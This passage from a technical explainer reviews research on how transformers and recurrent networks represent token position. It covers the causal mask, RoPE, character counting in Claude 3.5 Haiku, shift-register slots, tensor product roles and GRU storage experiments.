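Haviv and colleagues then tested whether order matters to the model's predictions. They picked a token at random, shuffled all the tokens before it and measured the loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing evenly among the 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary would give 10.8, so after shuffling the model did no better than guessing.

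They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The shuffling test shows that the model relies on order, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the absolute positions that the probe recovered. Shuffling breaks up every phrase in the text as well as changing every token's index, so a model that represented only which words were adjacent would also fail.

### How the causal mask reveals position

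Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the position signal comes from the causal mask. The mask fixes how many tokens each token can attend to, so a model could infer a token's position by estimating that number. To test this, they trained a model without a causal mask to fill in missing words. Its perplexity was 147 without positional encoding, compared with about 4 with any of the three encodings.

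As noted earlier, a single head that spreads its weight evenly can turn the mask into a position signal. Place a start marker before the fruit, so that *fig* is the second token and *lime* the sixth. Suppose the marker has the value 1 in some dimension and every other token has 0 there. If the query matrix is zero, all scores are equal, and the head at token $t$ outputs

$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \cdots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

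That is 1/2 at *fig*, 1/3 at *apple*, 1/4 at *plum*, 1/5 at *pear* and 1/6 at *lime*.

The signal changes by $1/(t(t+1))$ from position $t$ to $t+1$, so the difference between neighboring positions shrinks quickly. It is 0.05 between *plum* and *pear*, about 0.0001 at the hundredth token, and about 0.000001 at the thousandth. This is consistent with the probe becoming less precise at later positions, but it does not show that the trained model used such a head.

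A causal mask alone is not enough to give a transformer position information. If the input is one token repeated, with no start marker and no positional encoding, every head averages identical values, so every position has the same vector at every layer. The first token has to be distinguishable from later ones. Ordinary text meets this condition without a special marker because the first token attends only to itself. A first-layer head returns the first token's value unmixed but returns a mixture of values for every later token.

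One layer cannot exploit that difference. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains why two layers can. Take the lists *fig apple plum* and *apple fig plum*. At *plum*, a first-layer head without encoding averages over the same three tokens in both lists, so its output is the same. But the first layer has already processed *fig* differently, because *fig* could attend only to itself in the first list but also to *apple* in the second. A second-layer head at *plum* averages over these first-layer outputs, so its result can depend on the order.

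Irie traces the finding to 2019 work in which he and his colleagues trained 12-, 24- and 42-layer models without positional encoding. In those models, the first attention layer mostly attended to the current token, and the second spread its attention evenly over the context, much like the head in the example. Irie's argument shows that two token orders can lead to different vectors, but not that a later layer can easily read an index from them.

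Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, traced how position information spreads from the first tokens to later ones. They further trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters in several versions, including one without positional encoding and one with RoPE. Like Song and Zhong, they computed position vectors by averaging over texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct position vectors, but by the seventh layer, tokens across the whole 2,048-token context did.

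They also removed parts of the early tokens' vectors from attention and recomputed the position vectors of tokens after the 256th. The table gives the results for the model without position encoding, whose perplexity was 7.6 before anything was removed.

| Removed from attention | Cosine of later position vectors with the originals | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Position part of tokens 1–4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 |
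| Everything but the position part of tokens 1–4 | 1.00 | 8.2 |
| Position part of tokens 4–256 | 0.91 | 13.4 |

Later tokens thus depend on the position part of the first few tokens and hardly at all on what those tokens are. The rotary version also depended on the position part. When Dong and colleagues gave its first four tokens the average position vector of the whole context, the cosine fell to 0.17 and perplexity again passed 1,000. A model with perplexity that high has stopped working, so some of the change in its position vectors may result from that general failure.

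The mask also makes attention favour recent tokens. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a transformer with no learned weights, in which each token's vector serves as its query, key and value. If the five fruit have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, nothing in the input favours any of them. The formula in the proof then gives second-layer scores at *lime* of 0.10 for *fig*, 0.12 for *apple*, 0.13 for *plum* and 0.14 for *pear*.

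After the first layer, each earlier vector overlaps with *lime*'s by the same amount. But *fig*'s vector is longer than *pear*'s because it averages over fewer tokens. The model rescales all vectors to the same length before it computes scores, which reduces the overlap of the longer vectors most and so favors recent tokens. This preference was much stronger than in this calculation in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained without positional encoding, because the learned weights amplified it. It is still far from enough for index lookup, because it ranks positions without numbering them.

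### Absolute position in rotary models

Under RoPE, a head's scores depend only on distance as long as its queries and keys carry no information about position. Its attention weights can depend on absolute position even then. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to the denominator of the softmax. Counting positions from zero, with $f$ for the score at each distance, the weight is

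$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}.$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every new token. If all scores are equal, the previous token gets half the weight at the second token and a fifth at the fifth token. The head that turns a start marker into $1/t$ is an example of this effect.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much attention scores in trained models depend on absolute position. They fitted each head's scores with one free value per distance, then added the positions $i$ and $j$ as predictors and recorded how much more of the variance the fit explained. Averaged over all heads, the gain was between 1% and 2% in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. It was between 25% and 31% for queries among the first five tokens, but below 4% from the thirteenth token on and about 0.3% after the two-hundredth. This signal would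 therefore give a model little help in finding items in a list that begins several hundred tokens into a prompt.

When the researchers removed the mask, the average gain fell by 65% in Llama, 91% in Qwen and 88% in Mistral. They attribute that share of the signal to the mask and the rest to position information already in the residual stream.

This division is approximate at best. For Mistral, the share attributed to the residual stream is 12% when averaged over heads, about half for the first five tokens, and 66% when averaged layer by layer. The measure also uses attention scores from before the softmax, which the softmax denominator in the same layer cannot affect. The mask's contribution must therefore have come from earlier layers through the residual stream, so the two sources are not really separate. Removing the mask from a model trained with it also changes every vector the model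 computes.

The first token seems to be one source of the signal that remains without the mask. That token attends only to itself, so its vector at each layer is identical in every text that begins with the same start marker, and later heads can use it as a fixed reference point. In Llama, replacing the marker's initial vector with that of a random token removed 40% of the signal that remained at the first five tokens without the mask.

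Ruscio and colleagues could not localise the signal any further. In Llama 3.2 1B, they removed the single direction that best predicted position, and the signal fell by 3%. If position occupies about ten dimensions in this model, as it does in Llama 2, removing one should leave most of the signal intact. Disabling the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced the signal by 8%, less than the 17% from disabling 52 random heads. They also did not connect the signal to any behaviour, so it is unknown whether these models use it to find tokens.

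### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed evidence that a model uses a stored position comes from a different count, the number of characters in a line of text. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

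For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the model's vectors after its early layers. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. They call such a curve a manifold, a shape on which one number, here the count, specifies each point. Probes could predict the count from individual vectors with a typical error of about five characters.

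A curve has two advantages over a straight line. On a straight line, representing 150 distinguishable counts would require either very long vectors or very small steps between neighbours. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. A model can also rotate a curve with a single matrix, which Haiku does to compare two counts.

One count is the number of characters so far in the current line. The other is the width of earlier lines, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve against the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that both lie on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$. If the head turns the count forward by $\omega\epsilon$ before comparing them, the score is

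$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when $\epsilon$ characters remain. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break. The formula resembles the one for a rotary head, but RoPE imposes its angles on the queries and keys, whereas here training has produced both the angles in the residual stream and the rotation in the head's weights.

A single attention head's output is ambiguous about how many characters remain in the line. For example, one head has about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve with a different point for each number of remaining characters. Later layers compare that number with the length of the likely next word and predict a line break if the word will not fit.

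Two experiments show that the model depends on the count. Removing the count's directions from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In the second experiment, the text had a width of 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, *aluminum* with its full stop, needed 10 more. The model predicted a line break. The researchers then changed the vectors $a$ at the last two tokens in three early layers:

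$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$. This formula applies to the last token, and they adjusted the one before it to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the count was enough to alter whether the model predicted a break. Since the edit left the words in place, the count itself must influence the prediction.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a weaker dependence in another model. Removing the directions of a similar curve at layer 5 made little difference at the usual line widths, but increased the error as lines grew wider. That model may have a second way to judge when a line is full.

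Haiku computes its character count from attention to a landmark, the preceding line break. Each of the main heads in the first layer attends to the break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually shifts to more recent tokens. The head's output approximates the number of tokens since the break multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. As with the head that outputs $1/t$, the amount of attention to the landmark depends on how far back it is.

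The count goes wrong if the heads attend to the wrong characters. Two at signs in a row often mark the start of a section in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted them into the *aluminum* prompt, heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to the at signs, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

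A token's index is its place in the whole text, while a character count restarts at each line break. If *fig apple plum pear lime* is the first line of a text and each fruit is one token, the indices are 1 to 5, but the character counts at the end of each fruit, including spaces, are 3, 9, 14, 19 and 24. If the line is *kiwi mango date melon peach* instead, the indices are the same but the counts are 4, 10, 15, 21 and 27. Gurnee and colleagues at first trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width and made little progress, because the model did not store that quantity cleanly. Models may keep several such counts at once, including one for the order in which a text mentions its facts.

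In the line-break task, the heads compare a count with a width and attend to a line break, which they can recognise by content, so this task also doesn't require the model to retrieve a token by its number. But index lookup needs the same kind of comparison. A model that stored each token's index on a curve could rotate the query's number to match that index. Unlike the rotary solution for a single list length, this would work for lists of any length the curve covers.

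### Position in the last layers

Position information fades late in the network. In all four of Haviv and colleagues' models, including the one with learned position vectors, the probe's error rose again in the final layers. Song and Zhong found that the position part can collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers.

Information about the input token fades in a similar way. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on different tasks and estimated how much information each layer's vectors contained about the input token and about the token to predict. In the model trained to predict the next word, information about the input fell from layer to layer while information about the next word rose. In the model trained to fill in missing words, information about the input fell at first and then recovered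 in the top two layers, because the model needed it for its output.

The last layer of a next-word model only has to supply a prediction, and a token's own position is of little use there once earlier layers have used it. A head that finds its target through position vectors in the residual stream therefore has to do so before those vectors fade. RoPE doesn't have this limit because it rotates queries and keys in every layer. Barbero and colleagues found a positional head even in the last layer of Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE.

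## Recurrent networks that shift tokens through fixed slots

A recurrent network has to record the order of the whole list in its single hidden state. The most direct way is to divide the state into a row of slots that each hold one token. At every step, the contents of each slot move to the next one, and the new token enters at one end of the row. A token's slot therefore shows how many steps ago it arrived.

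### Three tokens in three slots

Suppose each token is a vector of $d$ numbers and the state has three slots of that size. The update is

$$h_t = \Phi\, h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \\ I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix. The first two rows of $\Phi$ move the contents of slots 2 and 3 to slots 1 and 2. The last row carries slot 1 round to slot 3, where new tokens also enter. The network always outputs the contents of slot 3. If it reads *fig apple plum* and then receives no further input, its state develops as follows.

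| Step | Input | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | – | – | fig |
| 2 | apple | – | fig | apple |
| 3 | plum | fig | apple | plum |
| 4 | none | apple | plum | fig |
| 5 | none | plum | fig | apple |
| 6 | none | fig | apple | plum |

From step 4 on, slot 3 holds *fig*, *apple* and *plum* in turn, so the network copies the list. If $\Phi$ were the identity matrix, all three tokens would be added together in slot 3, and *plum apple fig* would give the same sum as *fig apple plum*.

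A network can copy a list without choosing a slot, because each step shifts the next token to the output. To look up a token by index, it must choose a slot based on the index and, if the index counts from the start, the list's length. In a row of $s$ slots, after $N$ tokens, the $p$-th token from the start is in slot $s-N+p$. The second token from the end is always in slot $s-1$, because each slot corresponds to a fixed position from the end of the list.

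Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, tested whether a built-in shift helps with copying. They arranged a network's units in rings of 100 and set the recurrent weights to a shift matrix before training. A comparison network started from the identity matrix. Both had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay. The comparison network lost accuracy when the delay exceeded about 10 steps, even with 625 units and nearly 40 times as many parameters as the shifting network. The shifting network was still perfect at 480 steps. Training could have changed the identity matrix into a shift, but evidently did not.

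The shift has to be almost exact. In the general form that Keller and colleagues start from, each unit passes on a fraction $\nu$ of its contents and keeps the rest. With $\nu = 0.9$, only 35% of a token is in the right slot after ten steps, and the rest is in the slots behind it, mixed with later tokens.

### An orthogonal solution to the copy task

*Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (Henaff, Szlam and LeCun, 2016) constructs a network that copies symbols by rotating its whole state, which shows that slots need not be separate blocks of units. In the paper's version of the copy task, the network reads $S$ symbols, $T-1$ blanks and a delimiter, then must repeat the symbols in order.

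The state has $d$ pairs of dimensions and one extra dimension, or $2d+1$ numbers in total. At each step, pair $j$ turns by the angle

$$\frac{2\pi\, l_j}{T+S},$$

where $l_j$ is a whole number drawn at random between 1 and $T+S$. The pairs turn at different rates, but after $T+S$ steps each has made a whole number of turns and is back where it started. If $Q$ is the matrix that performs one step of all these rotations, then $Q^{T+S} = I$.

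Each symbol has a random vector of length 1, which the network adds to the state when it reads the symbol. Write $u_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th symbol in the list. At the first step of recall, $T+S$ steps after the first symbol arrived, the rotating part of the state is

$$u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{S} Q^{1-j} u_j .$$

The first symbol's vector is back in its original direction, while the others are still rotated away from theirs. The network scores each possible symbol by taking the dot product of that symbol's vector with the state. The first symbol scores about 1, and the other terms in the state add only noise. One step later, the second symbol's vector returns to its original direction. Like rotary encoding, this network represents position as an angle, but here the angle depends on how many steps ago a symbol arrived.

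The extra dimension controls when the network starts to recall the list. The network outputs blanks while this dimension is negative. For three symbols and $T = 10$, its value is −1 after the symbols and −10 after the blanks. The delimiter adds 14, which raises it to 4, and it then falls to 3, 2 and 1 as the network recalls the list.

Henaff and colleagues estimate the squared size of the noise at about $(S-1)/d$. To hold it to 0.1 for ten symbols, $d$ must be about 90, which gives a state of 181 numbers. The state must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the list, but a longer delay changes the angles without requiring a larger state.

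The solution works only for the delay built into its angles. In the network for three symbols and $T=10$, if the delimiter arrives two steps late, *fig* and *apple* have already passed through alignment, so the first output is *plum*. If it arrives two steps early, no symbol is aligned yet, and the network outputs noise until *fig* aligns.

With a fixed delay, networks with linear updates and 80 units learned to copy almost immediately if they started from a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles). Such a matrix is already close to the solution, because any orthogonal matrix consists of rotations in suitable coordinates and training only has to adjust their angles. An LSTM eventually learned the task, but networks with linear updates that started from the identity matrix never did.

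When the delimiter arrived at a random time, none of the linear networks did better than chance, even with delays of at most about 100 steps. The LSTM learned this version too, but slowly. Henaff and colleagues knew of no linear or simple recurrent network that could solve it with a state whose size did not grow with $T$. A network that can multiply its state by its input could solve it, but their construction needs another $d^2$ numbers to track how far the state has rotated.

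For a known list, a different read-out can replace the waiting. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks with fixed random input weights $\Phi_{\text{in}}$ and a fixed orthogonal recurrent matrix $W$. After $M$ inputs $a(1), \ldots, a(M)$ and without noise, the state is

$$x(M) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W^{M-m}\, \Phi_{\text{in}}\, a(m).$$

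The read-out recovers the input from $K$ steps back by comparing the state with $W^K \Phi_{\text{in}}$, the symbol vectors rotated $K$ times. Each distance from the end has its own read-out, so the network can return the second-to-last token without first cycling through the others. This still requires a way to choose the read-out that matches the query.

### Slots in a learned basis

The three-slot matrix above is also orthogonal, and applying it three times returns every token to its original slot. Its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, 120 degrees apart. In other coordinates, the matrix would look like one of Henaff and colleagues' rotations, with no visible slots. A trained network could likewise have slots spread over all its units.

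In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) looked for such slots, which they call variable memories. Each is a position subspace, a set of directions in the hidden state that holds one input vector. The theory is named after models of episodic memory, in which recalling one stored item leads to the next. Similarly, the recurrent weights link each slot to the next, whatever the slots contain.

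In the theory, the recurrent weight matrix is

$$W_{hh} = \Xi\, \Phi\, \Xi^{\dagger}.$$

The columns of $\Xi$ are the slot directions, and its pseudo-inverse $\Xi^{\dagger}$ recovers the slots' contents from the state. $\Phi$ moves each slot's contents down by one and fills the last slot with a function $f$ of all the slots. The network outputs the last slot's contents. For copying, $f$ returns the contents of slot 1, as in the three-slot example. For other tasks, $f$ can combine several earlier inputs.

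Karuvally and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks with tanh activation on four tasks of this kind. In the copying task, the network received eight vectors, each with eight entries of +1 or −1, then had to repeat them over and over. The other three tasks used different linear functions $f$. To compare a trained network with the theory, they approximated the network with a linear one and measured how far the angles of the linear network's eigenvalues were from those of $\Phi$. The table gives the average error over 20 random seeds, presumably in radians, with test accuracy in brackets. A dash means the learned matrix used a different number of dimensions from $\Phi$, so no comparison was possible. The weight penalty, where used, was 0.001.

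| Task | 64 units | 64 units, penalty | 128 units | 128 units, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | – (97%) | – (88%) | 0.0005 (100%) | – (93%) |
| Second task | 0.0075 (100%) | – (85%) | 0.0055 (98%) | 0.0031 (98%) |
| Third task | 0.0026 (100%) | 0.0010 (97%) | 0.0031 (98%) | 0.0005 (100%) |
| Fourth task | 0.0112 (94%) | 0.0011 (100%) | 0.0022 (100%) | 0.0006 (100%) |

Where the comparison was possible, the eigenvalues matched the theory very closely. In copying, neighbouring groups of eigenvalues are 0.79 radians apart, so an error of 0.0005 is negligible. But copying matched in only one of the four settings, even though Karuvally and colleagues describe the networks as converging consistently to the theory. One of the other settings clearly failed because eight vectors of eight entries need 64 dimensions, which is all that a 64-unit network has.

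The eigenvalues are weaker evidence for slots than the small errors suggest, because any linear network that repeats eight arbitrary vectors of this kind must have eight eigenvalues at each of the same eight angles. Its state can also always be rewritten as slots by grouping directions by how many steps remain before their contents reach the output. The close match shows that the tanh networks behave almost linearly on these tasks, so they can be described using either slots or rotations.

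The researchers also recovered the slots from the network's weights. They treated the directions that the output weights read as the last slot, then found the others by repeatedly applying the recurrent weights, discarding directions along which activity dies out. In these new coordinates, the eight inputs to a copying network moved along one slot per step, a pattern that was not visible in the hidden state's original units. The weight matrix also showed the predicted shift, with $f$ in the last row. In the second task, the network dropped entries from a slot once no later output depended on them.

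This recovery can fail even if the eigenvalues match, because small errors in the pseudo-inverse can distort the coordinates. *Hidden Traveling Waves Bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) identifies another cause. If the network applies $f$ while it is still reading, partial results mix with the inputs. For example, if $f$ were the sum of all slots, the second slot would contain a mixture of the first two inputs. Copying avoids this because slot 1 stays empty until the eighth input arrives.

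The 2024 work treats the same circuit as a set of waves, because every token keeps moving and none stays in a fixed register. It also describes how the circuit helps training. Early in training, an input's influence on the error gradient shrank exponentially with how far back the input was. Once the largest eigenvalue reached the unit circle, this decay almost disappeared. Karuvally and colleagues also note that H3, a state-space model, begins training with a shift matrix in which the first slot does not feed back into the last.

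Neither work tests whether changing the contents of one slot changes only the matching output, though researchers have run that kind of test on gated networks. The tasks in the main experiments always have eight inputs, so the results cannot show whether a network counts from the start or the end of the input.

### Tokens bound to roles

Lists of different lengths can make that distinction. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, used them to test a more general description of the hidden state. In a tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, every token has a vector $f_i$, called the filler, and every position has a vector $r_i$, called the role. The state is a sum of their products:

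$$h \approx M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big).$$

The matrix $f_i \otimes r_i$ contains each entry of $f_i$ multiplied by each entry of $r_i$. Flattening turns the sum of these matrices into one long vector, and McCoy and colleagues added a linear map $M$ to fit that vector to the network's coordinates.

Take the list *fig apple*, with fillers $(1,0)$ for *fig* and $(0,1)$ for *apple*, and roles $r_1 = (1,0)$ and $r_2 = (1,1)$. The sum is

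$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by a vector that has a dot product of 0 with $r_1$ and 1 with $r_2$ retrieves the second token. The vector $(0,1)$ meets both conditions, and the result is $(0,1)$, the vector for *apple*. For the first token, the vector is $(1,-1)$ and the result is $(1,0)$, the vector for *fig*. The roles $r_1$ and $r_2$ are not orthogonal, but retrieval is exact because neither is a multiple of the other. If the roles were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each column of the matrix would be a slot holding one token.

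The definition does not specify what determines a token's role. In *fig apple plum pear lime*, *apple* could have the role "second from the left", "fourth from the right", or both as a pair, which McCoy and colleagues call a bidirectional role. Its role could also be defined by its neighbours, *fig* and *plum*, or by its place in a tree. In the simplest scheme, all tokens share one role, and the sum encodes which tokens occurred but not their order.

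The researchers trained GRU networks, each with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read a list of one to six digits from left to right, and the decoder produced the output from the encoder's final state of 60 numbers. For each role scheme, they fitted fillers, roles and $M$ to the encoder's states. They then gave the decoder the fitted sums in place of those states and counted how often the output was still right. This substitution accuracy tests more than a probe does, because the network's own decoder must be able to use the approximation.

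The table shows substitution accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks per task. In the interleaving task, the network alternates between outputting digits from the left and right ends of the list.

| Role scheme | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 87.1 | 6.2 | 26.9 | 89.5 |
| From the right | 11.2 | 98.6 | 18.1 | 89.5 |
| Bidirectional | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 |
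| Neighbours | 27.9 | 17.7 | 62.8 | 87.8 |
| Tree position | 24.6 | 20.4 | 35.7 | 89.0 |
| One shared role | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 89.2 |

Bidirectional roles should fit at least as well as left-to-right or right-to-left roles, because they include both positions. They are also more flexible, since lists of up to six digits allow 21 pairs of left and right positions but only six positions counted from one end. Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles is more informative. Copying networks mostly counted from the left and reversing networks from the right, which matches the order in which each decoder had to output the digits. For sorting, which does not depend on the original order, giving every digit the same role worked almost as well as the other schemes.

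These results rule out a plain shift register as the explanation for copying. If a linear network applies the same matrix at every step, a token's final vector depends only on how many steps ago it arrived, so its position is counted from the right, whatever the task. Reversing fits this pattern, but the copying networks must have used the GRU's gates or other nonlinear steps to encode each digit's position from the left. Henaff and colleagues' linear networks could copy because the length and delay were both fixed, which made counting from the end equivalent to counting from the start.

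Not every network fitted one of the six schemes. For copying with a bidirectional encoder and decoder, the best scheme reached a substitution accuracy of only 18%, although the networks got 83% right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may have used roles outside the six, some other kind of code, or no reliable code for order. They also analysed four pretrained sentence encoders. On most tasks, giving every word the same role approximated these encoders about as well as using positional roles, perhaps because their training did little to reward storing word order precisely.

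### When the list is longer than the row of slots

A shift register without the link from the first slot to the last loses its oldest token when a new one arrives. After reading *fig apple plum pear*, a register with three slots holds *apple*, *plum* and *pear*. The network can still answer queries about those three tokens, but not about *fig*.

With the link, *fig* returns to slot 3 as *pear* enters, so the slot holds their sum. If *fig* is $(1,-1)$ and *pear* is $(1,1)$, the sum is $(2,0)$, which is equally close to both. *Apple* and *plum* are unaffected until more tokens arrive.

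In a network with random rotations, each additional symbol adds noise to the recall of all the others. Henaff and colleagues estimate that with 128 pairs of dimensions, the squared noise is about 0.07 for ten symbols and 0.77 for a hundred, compared with a signal of 1. With a hundred symbols, errors become common throughout the list.

Frady and colleagues analyse a way to keep such a network usable on an endless stream. At each step, the network multiplies its old state by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1, so a token from $K$ steps ago has strength $\lambda^K$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a token drops to about 10% of its original strength after 22 steps. Old tokens then stop interfering with new ones, but the network can no longer retrieve them. A squashing function such as tanh has much the same effect. The best rate of forgetting depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise.

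Tensor products fail when there are more positions than dimensions for the roles. In the two-dimensional example above, a third role would have to be a combination of the first two, so no vector could pick out one role and cancel both others. McCoy and colleagues measured this by limiting the role dimensions in their approximation of a network that reversed lists of up to six digits. Substitution accuracy was 99% with six role dimensions, but fell to 67% with five, 37% with four and 14% with three, even though they enlarged the fillers to compensate.

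Trained networks can sometimes avoid the limit on linear slots by storing the same content in fewer dimensions. Karuvally and colleagues describe a network trained to repeat 16 vectors of five binary entries, which would take 80 dimensions at one per entry. Activity persisted in only 63 dimensions, so the network must have used a nonlinear code, and the method for recovering slots no longer gave readable results. This is compatible with the linear memory bound, which is measured in bits, not dimensions.

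## How trained gated networks store a sequence

In a gated network, a gate can let a token into some dimensions and then close, so that the token stays there instead of moving at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found this kind of storage in large GRUs that had learned to repeat a list. The smallest GRUs in the study stored the whole list along the same directions, with each position at its own scale.

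### GRUs trained to repeat a list

The repeat task is the copying task described earlier. Each list has one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, with repeats allowed. While repeating the list, the network receives each output as its next input, which matters a great deal in the small networks.

The full GRU equations are

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r),$$

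$$c_t = \tanh\big(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h\big), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot c_t .$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The last equation is the update introduced earlier, with $z_t$ as the update gate. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $c_t$. A linear layer and a softmax turn the state into an output. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs because an LSTM carries two state vectors from step to step, which complicates interventions.

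They trained five networks at each of six sizes on a million lists, then tested them on 5,000 new ones. The networks repeated the entire list correctly 95% of the time with 48 dimensions, 97% with 64, and 100% with 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. Nearly all the new lists must have had at least four tokens, because the million training lists include almost every possible shorter list.

A sequence of nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols carries about 44 bits, and the smallest network's state, with 48 numbers at 16 bits each, can hold 768 bits. Even this network therefore has far more capacity than the memory bound for recurrent models requires, and the open question is how each network arranges the tokens.

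### A subspace for each position

The researchers first tested whether the state has a separate subspace for each position in the list. They used interchange interventions on the state after the last token. Suppose the base list is *kiwi apple date pear* and the source list is *fig mango plum melon*. If they replace the base state's subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from the source state, the network should output *fig apple plum pear*.

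A subspace need not line up with individual dimensions of the state. The researchers therefore trained a rotation $R$, which expresses the state in new coordinates, and an assignment, which gives each coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the list's length. Let $a$ be a vector with a 1 for every coordinate that belongs to a chosen position and a 0 for the rest. The edited state is then

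$$h' = R^\top\big(a \odot R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-a)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The GRU's weights stay fixed. The GRU decodes the edited state, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ and the assignment to make the output match the target list. Assigning a coordinate to a position is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers used Gumbel-softmax. Each coordinate has a trainable score for every position. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to these scores and assigns the coordinate to the position with the highest total, but computes the gradient from a smooth softmax over the same totals.

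This procedure adapts distributed alignment search, which normally fixes the size of the subspace in advance (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Every list has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth, so a network might use larger subspaces for earlier positions. Csordás and colleagues therefore let training determine the sizes.

The swaps worked only in the large networks. They produced the target list 100% of the time with 1,024 dimensions and 91% with 512, but 18% with 256, 1% with 128 and almost never with 64 or 48. The paper's introduction includes the 128-dimensional networks among those with a subspace for each position, but their 1% success rate does not support this.

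The update gates show how a 1,024-dimensional network creates its subspaces. They closed sharply, at different times for different dimensions, and in the same pattern for every list. Dimensions whose gates close just after the third token keep storing *plum* however long the list becomes. This would explain how a GRU can number tokens from the start, which a shift register cannot do. McCoy and colleagues' copying networks mostly numbered tokens from the start.

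### A subspace for each pair of neighbours

The 256-dimensional networks repeated every list correctly, yet swapping single positions mostly failed. Csordás and colleagues next tested whether a subspace held two neighbouring tokens, such as *fig apple*, *apple plum* or *plum pear*. Such pairs are useful because the network receives each output as its next input. After outputting *apple*, it finds the stored pair that begins with *apple* and outputs the other half, *plum*.

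Content-based retrieval is ambiguous when a token repeats. In *fig apple plum apple lime*, both *plum* and *lime* follow *apple*. About three quarters of random nine-token lists from 30 symbols contain a repeat, so networks that get every list right must also use something besides content to choose between the tokens that follow a repeated one.

Under this hypothesis, changing one token requires replacing two pairs, the one that ends with the token and the one that begins with it. The researchers changed one token at a time, using source lists with the same neighbours on both sides. The intervention succeeded 97% of the time with 256 dimensions, 54% with 128, and 1% with 64 or 48.

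The pair test is easier than the test for single positions, which replaced about half the tokens at once. If swaps fail independently and three at once succeed 18% of the time, a single swap should succeed about 56% of the time. That is well below 97%, so the difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement at 256 dimensions. At 512 and 1,024 dimensions, success on the pair test is not very informative, because any network with a subspace for each position also passes it.

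### The onion representation

Neither kind of subspace explained the networks with 48 or 64 dimensions. Their update gates suggested another mechanism. In a 64-dimensional network, the gates closed gradually and all together as it read the list.

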